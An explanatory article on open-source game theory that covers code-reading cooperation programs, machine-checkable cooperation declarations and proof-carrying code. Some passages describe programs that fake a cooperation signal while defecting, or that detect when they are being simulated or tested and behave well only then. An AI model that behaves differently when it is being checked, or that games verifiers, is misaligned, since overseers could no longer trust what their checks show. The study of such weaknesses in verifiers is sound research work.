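# Machine-checkable declarations and certificates of an agent's cooperation policy

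## Why agents that read each other's code face many cooperation schemes

Open-source game theory studies games whose players act through computer programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. Critch, Dennis and Russell named the field in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). A program that can read its counterpart's code can check whether the counterpart will cooperate, and cooperate only if it will. Researchers have found several ways to write such a program, but programs based on different ideas sometimes fail to cooperate even when both owners want them to. One proposed remedy is for each agent (a program acting for an owner) to publish a statement of which counterparts it will cooperate with, along with machine-checkable evidence such as a formal proof, a digital signature or a hardware-signed report of the software it runs.

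In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the researcher Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that lets an AI system manage its donations to other charities and publishes the system's code. A second charity's system could read that code and base its own donations on what it finds.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, describes two programmers deciding whether to open their private disk space to public use: each would like the other's space and would rather keep their own. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give the game these payoffs:

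| Payoff to one player | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the counterpart's by 3, whatever the counterpart does. Two players who follow their own interest therefore both defect and get 0, when both could have cooperated and got 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

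In Tennenholtz's version of the game, each owner submits a program, which receives the text of the other program and then makes the owner's choice. This relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither owner gains by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, but many cooperative equilibria now exist as well.

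### Three cooperation schemes

A *cooperation scheme* is a rule by which a program decides, from information about its counterpart's program, whether to cooperate with it. The simplest rule compares texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program that uses it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(counterpart):
    if the counterpart's text equals my text: cooperate
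    otherwise: defect
```

Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one owner submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other owner's CliqueBot defects and the deviating owner gets at most 0. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates while its counterpart defects. It does all this without understanding the code it reads, which is probably why, as Oesterheld told Filan, several authors since the 1980s came up with the same program independently.

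Exact matching can enforce many outcomes besides an even split. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any achievable payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as under punishment by the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two matching programs could make one player always cooperate and the other cooperate 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the full cooperator averages 0.8 and the other player 2.4. Both would get 0 if the texts differed, so neither owner gains by switching programs. But if each owner submits the version that favours themselves, the texts differ and both get 0.

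FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe in the same paper, pays no attention to how the counterpart's text looks. It searches for a formal proof that the counterpart will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if there is one. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is rich enough to express facts about what programs output. Taken literally FairBot is not a program at all, since no procedure can decide in every case whether a proof exists. Critch and colleagues therefore work with a search that stops at proofs of *k* characters. They call the result DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues write it as DupocBot:

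```
DupocBot(k)(counterpart):
    for every text of at most k characters:
        if it is a valid proof that the counterpart
        cooperates with DupocBot(k): cooperate
    if no text was such a proof: defect
```

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot is unexploitable. By Löb's theorem, a theorem of logic, two DupocBots find the proofs they need and cooperate once *k* is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The pair is a program equilibrium because an owner who deviates can never get the 3 for defecting on a cooperator, and the next best payoff is the 2 that mutual cooperation already gives. The two programs can differ in spacing, naming and even programming language, since a proof concerns what the counterpart does.

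It might seem simpler to skip the logic, run the counterpart's program and copy whatever it does. If both programs work this way, each run starts another run and nothing ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removed the loop with a biased coin. The resulting program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and simulates the rest of the time:

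```
GroundedFairBot(counterpart):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the counterpart against GroundedFairBot
               and copy its choice
```

When two of these programs meet, each nested simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. One eventually does so by cooperating, and every program further up the chain copies it. The chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 when ε is 0.01. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens with cooperation and then copies the counterpart's last move.

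To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose an owner deviates to a program that cooperates with probability *q*. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Since cooperation gives the counterpart 3 and costs 1, the deviating owner averages

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

For ε below 2/3, this payoff rises with *q* and reaches 2 at *q* = 1, so full cooperation is the best reply. At exactly 2/3 every *q* earns 2, and above 2/3 defection is the best reply. Unlike CliqueBot and DupocBot, the program is not strictly unexploitable, because it still cooperates with probability ε against a counterpart that always defects. At ε = 0.01, however, the average loss is only 0.01, and the program can deal with code that nobody can analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that proving anything about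 the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, but running one is easy.

### How well-meant programs come to defect on each other

Trivial differences in source code can make two CliqueBots defect against each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that adding a comment to one copy is enough, and so is writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. Oesterheld gave Filan an example with an even smaller difference. One owner writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules are equivalent, but the programs are not identical, so both defect and each owner gets 0.

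Schemes that depend on behaviour are much more compatible with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The grounded program copies its opponent's choice, so the proof-based program is in much the same position as when it faces its own copy, and the same theorem of logic applies. CliqueBot defects against both, and they defect against it (the grounded program with probability 1 − ε). The result qualifies the worry about incompatible schemes, because two quite different approaches cooperate without having been designed to work together. However, it assumes unlimited proof search and does not extend to every reasonable variant.

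Barasz and colleagues designed one such variant, PrudentBot, because FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the counterpart defects against a program that always defects. No such proof exists for ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with everyone a fraction ε of the time, so the original PrudentBot defects against it. The 2022 note fixes this by having PrudentBot accept a proof that the counterpart defects with *high enough* probability, but making that fix required knowing about both programs.

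CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the two meet. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their proof system, in which CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects at every search limit. DupocBot defects because it finds no proof within its limit that CupodBot will cooperate, so CupodBot's owner gets −1 and DupocBot's owner gets 3.

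Limits on computation cause failures even between identical programs. Critch observes that when *k* is too small, a bounded FairBot defects on its own copy, and even on a program that does nothing but cooperate, because the proof does not fit. A larger *k* helps but makes the search longer, and it does not help with a program whose code is so tangled that its cooperation has no short proof. Critch and colleagues consider this a virtue of DupocBot because it rewards programs for being easy to verify. The owner of the tangled program may have meant well but still gets −1, because the program cooperates while DupocBot defects.

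Simulation can run out of time too. Suppose two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.01 run on a machine that stops after 300 nested simulations and counts an unfinished run as defection. The chance that a chain reaches this limit without finishing is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. In those runs, each program copies the forced defection from the simulation below it, so the outermost program defects. Filan took part in a tournament of code-reading programs that disqualified any entry that ran too long.

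An owner could try to patch CliqueBot by giving it a list of other programs to accept. Barasz and colleagues consider this and find the resulting cooperation both brittle and opaque. Somebody has to work out in advance which texts belong on the list, and the program cannot judge a newcomer for itself. They add that the owner must choose only programs that would cooperate back with the patched version. This rules out the original CliqueBot, which defects on the patched program because its text is different, so an owner who listed CliqueBot would get −1. Each new entry also changes the program's own text, so anyone who had listed the old text has to update their list, which changes their program's text too.

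### Agent A meets agent B

Suppose agent A honours all three schemes and meets an agent B written by strangers. B may be a DupocBot with a generous search limit, an ε-grounded FairBot, or a CliqueBot from another community. It may also be a program that closely resembles one of these but defects. A should cooperate if B will cooperate back, and defect otherwise.

A can try to find out by analysing B's code. For this it needs a *recogniser* for each scheme, the part of an agent that decides whether a counterpart follows a scheme the agent accepts. The recogniser for exact copies compares B's text with A's own, because a CliqueBot that is not a copy of A will defect on A however well A understands it. For the proof-based scheme, A must establish that B's proof search is sound, that B acts on the result, and that B's search limit is large enough for a counterpart like A. For the simulation scheme,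 A must establish that B really copies the simulated choice and that B's ε is above zero and at most 2/3. Strangers can write code that meets these conditions in endlessly many ways.

A's own size also matters. Critch proved that two bounded proof-searching programs will cooperate if, among other conditions, each one's search limit grows with the length of the other's code. Every recogniser that A's owner adds makes A longer, so B has more code to prove things about.

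The alternative is for B to publish a *declaration*, a statement of its cooperation policy. An agent's *cooperation policy* is its full conditional behaviour, including which counterparts it cooperates with and what it does otherwise. A declaration alone is worth very little. In the tournament that Filan entered, many programs cooperated with any program whose text contained a string that signalled cooperation. Oesterheld recalled that in an earlier contest, entrants looked for particular words in each other's code, and the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. B therefore has to supply evidence for its declaration. A declaration together with machine-checkable evidence is a *certificate*.

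Suppose a fraction *p* of the certificates A sees are true and the rest come from programs that defect. If A accepts them, it averages 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1. If it refuses, it defects, conditional cooperators defect in return, and it gets 0. In a single meeting, then, A does better by accepting whenever *p* exceeds one third, which is a low threshold. But *p* will not stay fixed, because A's code is open to inspection, including its rule for accepting certificates. An owner who finds a way to satisfy that rule with a defecting program gets 3 at every meeting with A. The evidence therefore has to hold up against people who have read the checker and looked for gaps in it.

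A's owner must decide whether checking B's certificate saves enough work, compared with analysing B's code, to justify the trust it requires. A must trust that it has understood B's policy correctly, that the program checking the proof is correct, that any third party vouching for B is honest and competent, and that the keys and hardware behind the signatures are secure. If any of these conditions fails, A can follow its own rules and still end up with −1.

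## What a declaration of cooperation policy must state

Evidence for B's declaration helps A only if the claim behind it bears on A's choice, and many true claims about a program do not. Write B(X) for the choice B makes when it meets a program X, with C for cooperate and D for defect. B's owner could publish four kinds of claim:

| Claim | In words | Formally | Trivial way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
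| Name claim | "My program is an instance of scheme *s*" | B belongs to the set *s* | depends on *s* |
| Cooperation claim | "Against every program with property *P*, I cooperate" | if *P*(X), then B(X) = C | always cooperate |
| Protection claim | "I never cooperate with a program that defects on me" | never both B(X) = C and X(B) = D | always defect |
| Refusal claim | "Against programs without *P*, I defect" | if not *P*(X), then B(X) = D | always defect |

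A name claim lets A rely on whatever researchers have proved about all instances of *s*, since those results hold for B too. For example, DupocBot is unexploitable at any search limit *k*, so A can infer the protection claim from that name alone. But A also needs to know *k* to tell whether B will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues show how much *k* can matter with CupodBot, which cooperates by default. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

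The name also has to refer to an exact definition. In the discussion under *Is there only one FairBot?*, one commenter describes a program that cooperates if there is a proof that there is a proof that its counterpart cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, so "FairBot" would be a natural name for it. But PrudentBot cooperates with the standard FairBot and defects against this one. A name is also useless to an agent that has never heard of the scheme. The other three claims describe behaviour, so A can use them without knowing how B works.

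### Why a promise to cooperate is not enough

CooperateBot is a program that ignores its counterpart's code and always cooperates, so it satisfies the cooperation claim for every *P*. If A's owner knows only that B's cooperation claim is true, B may well be CooperateBot, and against CooperateBot a selfish owner gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

Suppose A's owner thinks the probability is *r* that B would defect against a program that defects against B. A defecting program then gets 3(1 − *r*) on average, while a cooperating program with property *P* gets 2, so cooperating is better only if *r* is above one third. The cooperation claim is no reason for A's owner to raise *r*, because it is as true of CooperateBot as of a more careful program.

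Oesterheld gave Filan one reason to cooperate with CooperateBot anyway. An owner might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, and later programs in the same series, each of which checks how its counterpart treats the program before it. Anyone who defects on CooperateBot then risks losing more against the others. But this incentive comes from the other programs the owner might have submitted, and A's owner would have to know about them.

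Protection and refusal claims have the opposite weakness. DefectBot, which always defects, satisfies both. A gets −1 by cooperating with DefectBot and 0 by defecting, so these two claims alone don't show that A should cooperate.

### Which claims sustain mutual cooperation

It is enough for B's declaration to make a cooperation claim and a protection claim. If A's program defects on B, the protection claim implies that B defects too, and A's owner gets 0. If A's program cooperates, its owner gets at most 2, and gets exactly 2 if the program has property *P*. A selfish owner therefore does best with a program that has *P* and cooperates. If A's declaration makes the same two claims for a property that B has, neither owner gains by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

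These two claims can both be true only if every program with *P* cooperates with B. This rules out some properties that sound reasonable, such as "unexploitable". DefectBot is unexploitable, so B would have to cooperate with it.

A cooperation claim and a refusal claim together mean that B cooperates with every program that has *P* and defects on all others. Whether this sustains cooperation again depends on *P*. If any program with *P* defects on B, A's owner can submit that program and get 3. If none does, the protection claim follows. The drawback of a refusal claim is that B defects on programs that lack *P* but would have cooperated.

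If *P* is the obvious choice, "cooperates with me", the refusal claim becomes the protection claim, and the cooperation claim becomes "I never defect on a program that cooperates with me". No deterministic program that always reaches a decision can satisfy both claims against every counterpart. Each can be satisfied separately. CupodBot satisfies the cooperation claim, as Critch and colleagues show, and DupocBot satisfies the protection claim. But for any such program B, somebody can write a program X that runs B on X's own text and then does the opposite. If B cooperates with X, X defects and B breaks the protection claim. If B defects on X, X cooperates and B breaks the cooperation claim. B's owner therefore needs a narrower *P*, and finding a good one is hard.

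Programs that make random choices need a looser protection claim. The strict version is false of ε-grounded FairBot, which occasionally cooperates with a defector. Ensuring that no counterpart can average more than 2 against B is enough to remove the incentive to defect, but it protects B's owner much less. A program that cooperated with defectors two thirds of the time would give them an average of exactly 2 and lose an average of two thirds of a point per meeting. A declaration for a randomising program should therefore state both the most a counterpart can gain from it on average and the most its owner can lose on average.

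### Declarations that anyone can copy

The tournament in which many entrants cooperated on seeing a friendly string, as Filan recalled, shows what happens to a declaration without evidence. The page for the contest, Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, includes much of the code. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 games. A game gave 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 to a program that defected on a cooperator, who got 0. One entry was:

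```
r = c.includes("r = 1") ? 1 : 0;
```

Here `c` is the opponent's text, and setting `r` to 1 means cooperating. The entry, a string reader, cooperates with any program that contains the characters "r = 1", which was the entire code of the tournament's CooperateBot, apart from a semicolon. Another entrant's program began with "r = 1;" and then changed `r` so that it defected against 13 of the first 14 entries, including the string reader. It scored 74.9 points, compared with 55.0 for the string reader and 57.0 for always defecting.

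The string reader also wrongly defected on tit for tat, which would have cooperated but did not contain the string. Two other entries both cooperated until the opponent's first defection. The string reader cooperated with one of them only because its code began with a redundant "1 &&", which did not affect its choices.

Anyone can copy such a string into a program, even as a comment, because it need not affect what the program does. A defector gains more from adding it than a cooperator does, since the defector gets 3 where the cooperator gets 2. CliqueBot also compares text, but it is safe from this trick because it compares the whole program, and a copy of the whole program behaves the same way.

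Filan thought that simple text checks could be better than nothing for programs that cannot do much analysis. The string reader did slightly worse than DefectBot, although one entry in a repeated game is weak evidence. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that in another contest, with 21 entries, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random.

### Choosing the property: the case of "nice" programs

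*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an unsuccessful attempt to find a good *P*. The attempt was meant to avoid nested simulations, which become unmanageable with several players. If each ε-grounded program simulates *n* opponents, each run starts *n*(1 − ε) further runs on average. With two or more opponents and a small ε, that average is more than one, so the runs keep multiplying.

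The post proposes looking for a property called "nice" instead. A nice agent does not try to exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. The strategy is to cooperate with nice programs and defect against the rest, which amounts to a cooperation claim plus a refusal claim. A program following this strategy should itself be nice, so the author hoped that such programs would recognise each other and cooperate.

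The author first tried to test for niceness by simulation:

```
NiceProbeSimulator(counterpart):
    run the counterpart against CooperateBot
    if it cooperates: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

ε-grounded FairBot passes quickly, as it should. But so does this program:

```
AntiNiceProbeSimulator(counterpart):
    run the counterpart with nothing as its input
    if it returns a choice: copy that choice
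    if it crashes: defect
```

CooperateBot ignores its input, so it returns "cooperate" even when the input is empty, and AntiNiceProbeSimulator cooperates with it. NiceProbeSimulator tries to run the empty input as a program and crashes, so AntiNiceProbeSimulator defects on it. The author concludes that patching this trick would not help, since a program can always inspect its opponent and behave well whenever that opponent is an obvious test case.

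Some entries in the Manifold tournament similarly tried to detect when another program was simulating them. The winner avoided detection by building its own copy of the simulation routine, which made a simulated game look like a real one. It tested opponents by simulating them against tit for tat, and its code stayed private until the contest closed. If the other entrants had read the code in advance, their programs could have looked for that particular version of tit for tat and cooperated only with it, and an agent that publishes its test gives everyone the same opportunity.

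The second test, NiceProbeInspector, edits the counterpart's code before analysing it. It replaces each call to the inspector with the answer "cooperate", then cooperates if the edited code cannot defect. The edit also makes the analysis much easier, because the counterpart's code no longer refers back to the inspector's decision. ε-grounded FairBot passes again, since both of its branches now cooperate.

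A program can fool this test by cooperating only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. Hardly any sensible opponent does, so the program nearly always defects in real play. But a crude edit also replaces the call involving DefectBot with "cooperate", which makes the program look harmless. The proposed repair is to replace only the calls for the inspector's move against the program being inspected. Even then, the rules of the game would have to forbid programmers from renaming or copying the opponent inside their code, since they could use this to hide such calls from the edit.

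Two failures remained, and the author doubts that further patches would fix them. One is that NiceProbeInspector defects on its own copy, so both owners get 0. The copy never simulates its opponent, so the analysis has no simulation call to replace and cannot determine what the copy will do. If the program is nice, as intended, this defection also makes its cooperation claim false. The inspector could treat the copy's inspections like simulations and replace their results with "cooperate" too. But then a hostile program could rewrite its opponent's code to "always defect", inspect the rewritten code, and defect based on the result, and the replacement would make it pass as nice.

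The other failure involves BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if the time runs out. The edit removes the slow simulation, so the inspector correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates. In the game, BudgetBot may run out of time while simulating the inspector and defect, in which case the inspector's owner gets −1. Niceness describes what a program does once it predicts that its opponent will cooperate. It does not guarantee that the program will ever reach that prediction, so it does not meet the requirement that every program with *P* cooperates with B.

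The post does not show that a better property is impossible, and a closely related one works in theory. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* defines betrayal as defecting even though there is a proof that the counterpart cooperates. A fair program cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its counterpart will not betray it. Fair programs never betray anyone, because a proof that the counterpart cooperates also yields a proof that it will not betray them, and so they cooperate. When two programs can each prove that the other is fair, both therefore cooperate. This property does cover a program's own copy. The fairness post's author commented that it seemed to be the version of niceness for programs that use proofs.

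But the argument only requires that a proof exist, however long it is. Once programs have limited time to search, a fair program may fail to find the proof it needs, and BudgetBot's problem returns. A commenter on the niceness post suggested giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, some of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. An allowance would not guarantee recognition, but B's owner could state it in the cooperation claim: "I cooperate with every program that has *P*, if I can confirm this within *n* steps."

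### What an outsider can verify

The word "believes" in the definition of niceness raises a problem that researchers on agent communication languages faced in the 1990s. These languages were meant to let software agents from different organisations exchange messages with agreed meanings. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) asked how to define those meanings so that an independent observer could determine whether an agent respected them. Under the standard for one such language, developed by a body called FIPA, an agent that sends an "inform" message must believe what the message says. Nobody could check this because nobody knew how to tell what an arbitrary program believed. Singh raised the same objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, arguing that outsiders have no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions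 of independently built agents.

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), Wooldridge replaced belief with knowledge defined by the program's internal state. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation where the agent's internal state would be the same. For example, a program whose variable *x* is 7 knows that *x* is 7. An observer with the code can therefore derive what the program knows at each step and compare it with what its messages require.

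Wooldridge's language also has two messages for making promises. An agent that sends "commit" must know that it will perform an action before some condition comes true, and one that sends "refrain" must know that it will not perform the action until the condition is true. B's refusal claim fits the second form quite well, since B refrains from cooperating until it has established *P*. Wooldridge illustrates the method with an eight-line program that promises not to announce that *x* is greater than 6 until *x* equals 7, and then counts up from 5. He describes the proof that the program keeps this promise as straightforward but somewhat lengthy, and the programs of real agents are vastly longer.

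In B's declaration, *P* should therefore refer to what programs do, or to facts about their code and internal state. No one can verify "cooperates with every program that it believes to be friendly" until "believes" has a definite meaning. The two tests for niceness were attempts to give it one by treating the result of a simulation as the belief. Even a well-defined claim may be true but unprovable in the system that A uses, which matters when B's evidence is a formal proof.

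### Which acts count, and where

Everyone agrees on what cooperation is when there are only two actions, but most dealings between agents offer many, and agents may disagree about which ones count as cooperating. Oesterheld told Filan that a program should still get a decent result when its counterpart cooperates "in slightly the wrong way". He saw no settled answer to how much a program should punish a counterpart for defecting 5% more often than it should.

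The payoffs used so far at least give a lower limit on how often B must defect. If the counterpart cooperates with probability *q* and B cooperates with probability *f*, the counterpart averages 3*f* − *q*. To keep this from exceeding 2, *f* must be at most (2 + *q*)/3. Against a counterpart that cooperates 95% of the time, B can therefore cooperate up to about 98.3% of the time without letting the counterpart gain from its defections. B could also defect every time, which would give the counterpart an average of −0.95. Both responses fit the words "I punish defection", so B's declaration has to state the exact rule.

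Agents can also disagree about how to share the gains. The two matching programs discussed earlier give one owner an average of 0.8 and the other 2.4. If A gets the 2.4, its owner might count this as cooperation, while B's owner accepts only an even split. Each could sincerely declare "I cooperate with programs that cooperate with me", and both could end up with 0. Oesterheld suggested that a program might stay partly cooperative when the other side asks for too much, and punish it just enough to make asking unprofitable. With these payoffs, B would hold A's average slightly below 2. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* describes an experiment in which participants publish their strategies in ordinary language and the players divide a sum of money, so a strategy of "cooperating" means very little until its author specifies a share.

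The declaration must also specify the interactions it covers. Suppose a charity's donation system declares that it will match any gift from another charity's system if that system has property *P*. The other charity needs to know the maximum amount, the deadline, and whether the promise still holds after the next software update. Wooldridge notes that the condition in a "commit" message may never come true, so the promised action may never happen. A promise to match a gift "before the campaign closes" therefore guarantees little if the campaign can stay open for ever. The declaration must also identify the systems it binds. Otherwise the charity could comply with it and still use a second, unlisted system to refuse the same request.

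## Attaching a proof to the program

If B's owner could supply a formal proof of B's cooperation and protection claims, A would only have to check the proof, which is usually far easier than analysing B's code. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to deliver proofs along with programs so that operating systems could run strangers' code safely.

### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, worked with packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network messages to pass to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty or malicious one could do a lot of damage there. Their solution was *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a formal proof that it meets the recipient's stated requirement. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the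 code at full speed.

The recipient first publishes a safety policy with three parts. The *precondition* lists what the recipient guarantees when it starts the code, such as which memory addresses the code may use. A set of axioms and inference rules determines what counts as a proof. A program called the *verification-condition generator* reads the supplied code and outputs the statement that the supplier has to prove.

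Necula and Lee's example is a kernel that keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. Without the details of the machine language, their sample program looks like this:

```
1. load the data word
2. load the tag
3. add 1 to the loaded data word
4. if the tag is 0, go to step 6
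5. store the new data word in the table
6. return
```

The generator works backwards from the end of the program, collecting requirements. Step 6 adds none. Step 5 requires the data word to be writable. Step 4 makes this requirement conditional, because the program reaches step 5 only if the tag is not 0. Steps 2 and 1 require both parts of the entry to be readable. The supplier therefore has to prove that, whenever the precondition holds, both parts are readable and, if the tag is not 0, the data word is writable. The precondition guarantees almost exactly this, so the proof is short, and the checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds. If the programmer had forgotten step 4, the supplier would have to prove that the data word is always writable, and no such proof exists.

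The supplier runs the same generator to find out what to prove, and sends the finished proof with the code. The recipient then runs the generator on the code it received and checks the proof against the result. Tampering with the code usually changes the statement to be proved, so the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code is safe too. A year later, Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the supplier does the hard work only once, no matter how often the code runs.

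Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, using a 175-MHz workstation:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and sometimes a person first had to add a new fact about arithmetic to the proving program. The filters ran about ten times faster than filters that the kernel interpreted and checked for safety as they ran. For the last filter in the table, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or about one second of traffic on the measured network.

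These programs are very small, and none contains a loop. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction routine with a loop, but they had to handwrite its *loop invariant*, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. They considered finding such invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially when it has long sequences of conditionals. That could be a problem for an agent that tests its counterpart against one scheme after another.

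### Compilers and the trusted base

Programmers usually write source code, which a compiler translates into machine code. If the compiler has a bug, a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Adam Chlipala's essay about AI agents that exchange code, describes two solutions. A *certified* compiler, such as CompCert, comes with a proof that it always translates correctly. A *certifying* compiler translates the proof along with the program, so each program comes with a proof about its compiled code. Chlipala compares the first to a building firm that has convinced experts it only builds good houses, and the second to a firm that delivers each house with documents showing that it is sound.

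Certifying compilers suit strangers better, because A only has to check the proof that comes with B, whereas a certified compiler requires A to know that B's owner really used it. Necula proposed certifying compilers partly because he doubted that searching for proofs about finished machine code would work for programs of realistic size.

A still has to trust whatever does the checking. The *trusted base* of a certificate is everything that must be correct or honest for its conclusion to hold. Necula and Lee's proof checker was only about five pages of C code, but the trusted base also includes the verification-condition generator. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel 2001) notes that the generator in one later system had 23,000 lines. A bug in the generator can make both sides work on the wrong statement, and a flawless proof of that statement would then pass the check.

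Appel's *foundational* version removes the generator. The recipient describes in logic what each machine instruction does, leaving out any step that breaks the safety rules. A program is safe if the description allows a next step from every state the program can reach. The supplier must prove this from basic axioms of logic and arithmetic, and must also prove any general rules that earlier systems had built in.

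*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a system with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java programs. The paper cites a finding that early web browsers with Java support averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ would have about twelve such bugs and the new system about one. This crude estimate suggests that even a very small trusted base may contain errors.

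The checker, including the code that loads and starts the program, accounts for only about 800 of those lines. Another 1,865 state the theorem that suppliers have to prove, and most of these describe the processor. Suppliers have a harder job because they must prove more from scratch. The project began in 1999 and did not have all its parts ready until 2005, according to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* page.

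### A safety policy for cooperation

In the cooperation game, A is the recipient and B's owner is the supplier. A's policy needs a definition of what a program does when it receives another program's text, which takes the place of the processor description. The precondition is the rules of the game, for example that B receives its counterpart's complete text and has an hour to choose. A replaces the memory-safety requirement with a cooperation claim for some property *P* and a protection claim, which together sustain mutual cooperation.

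Suppose B is DupocBot with search limit *k* and meets a program X. B's code has two endings: it cooperates if its proof search succeeds and otherwise defects. A generator could work backwards from these endings, just as it did for the table program:

- For the cooperation claim, the first ending is fine, and the second must never happen when X has *P*. B's owner therefore has to prove that, for every X with *P*, there is a proof of at most *k* symbols that X cooperates with B.
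- For the protection claim, the second ending is fine. B's owner has to prove that whenever B's search succeeds, X really does cooperate.

The protection claim is the easier of the two. It holds for every X and every *k* because B's proof system proves only true statements, and Duclaux and colleagues have a machine-checked proof of the claim. A must check the proof in a stronger system than B's, because no consistent proof system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

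The difficulty of the cooperation claim depends on *P*. Suppose only CooperateBot has *P*. Duclaux and colleagues' proof for this case goes roughly as follows:

1. CooperateBot consists of a single instruction to cooperate. It therefore cooperates with DupocBot, whatever DupocBot's search limit is. This general statement has a proof of some fixed length *N*.
2. To get the statement for one particular *k*, substitute that number into the general statement. Writing *k* in binary takes only about log₂ *k* digits, so the proof becomes only slightly longer.
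3. If *k* is large enough, the whole proof has at most *k* symbols. DupocBot therefore finds it and cooperates.

Suppose *N* is 5,000 and the substitution takes 20 symbols for each binary digit of *k*. If *k* is 10,000, which has 14 binary digits, the proof needs 5,280 symbols and fits. If *k* is 5,000, the proof does not fit, and DupocBot defects.

The actual value of *N* is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues use a theorem of logic that guarantees the proof in step 1 exists but doesn't produce it. They therefore show that the result holds for all sufficiently large *k*, but not how large *k* must be. B's owner has to pick a definite limit, say a million, and A needs to know that a million is enough. To establish that, the owner would have to write out the proof in step 1 and count its symbols.

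CooperateBot is also an easy counterpart because it ignores DupocBot's code. If *P* covers programs that search for proofs about B, the argument becomes circular and needs further tools.

If every recipient set its own policy for what must be proved, B's owner might need a separate proof for each one. Necula and Lee suggest that the supplier could instead propose a policy, which the recipient accepts if it implies some basic notion of safety. Similarly, B's owner could publish one claim and prove that it implies the claim A requires. For example, an owner who has published a refusal claim could derive the protection claim by also proving that no program with *P* defects on B.

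### Finding a proof and checking one

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose somebody had written one, called Decide, that always answers correctly. Somebody else could then write this program:

```
Contrary(counterpart):
    run Decide on Contrary's own text
    if the answer is "cooperates with CooperateBot": defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

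Whatever Decide answers about Contrary is wrong, so Decide cannot exist. The same argument works for most interesting questions about what programs do.

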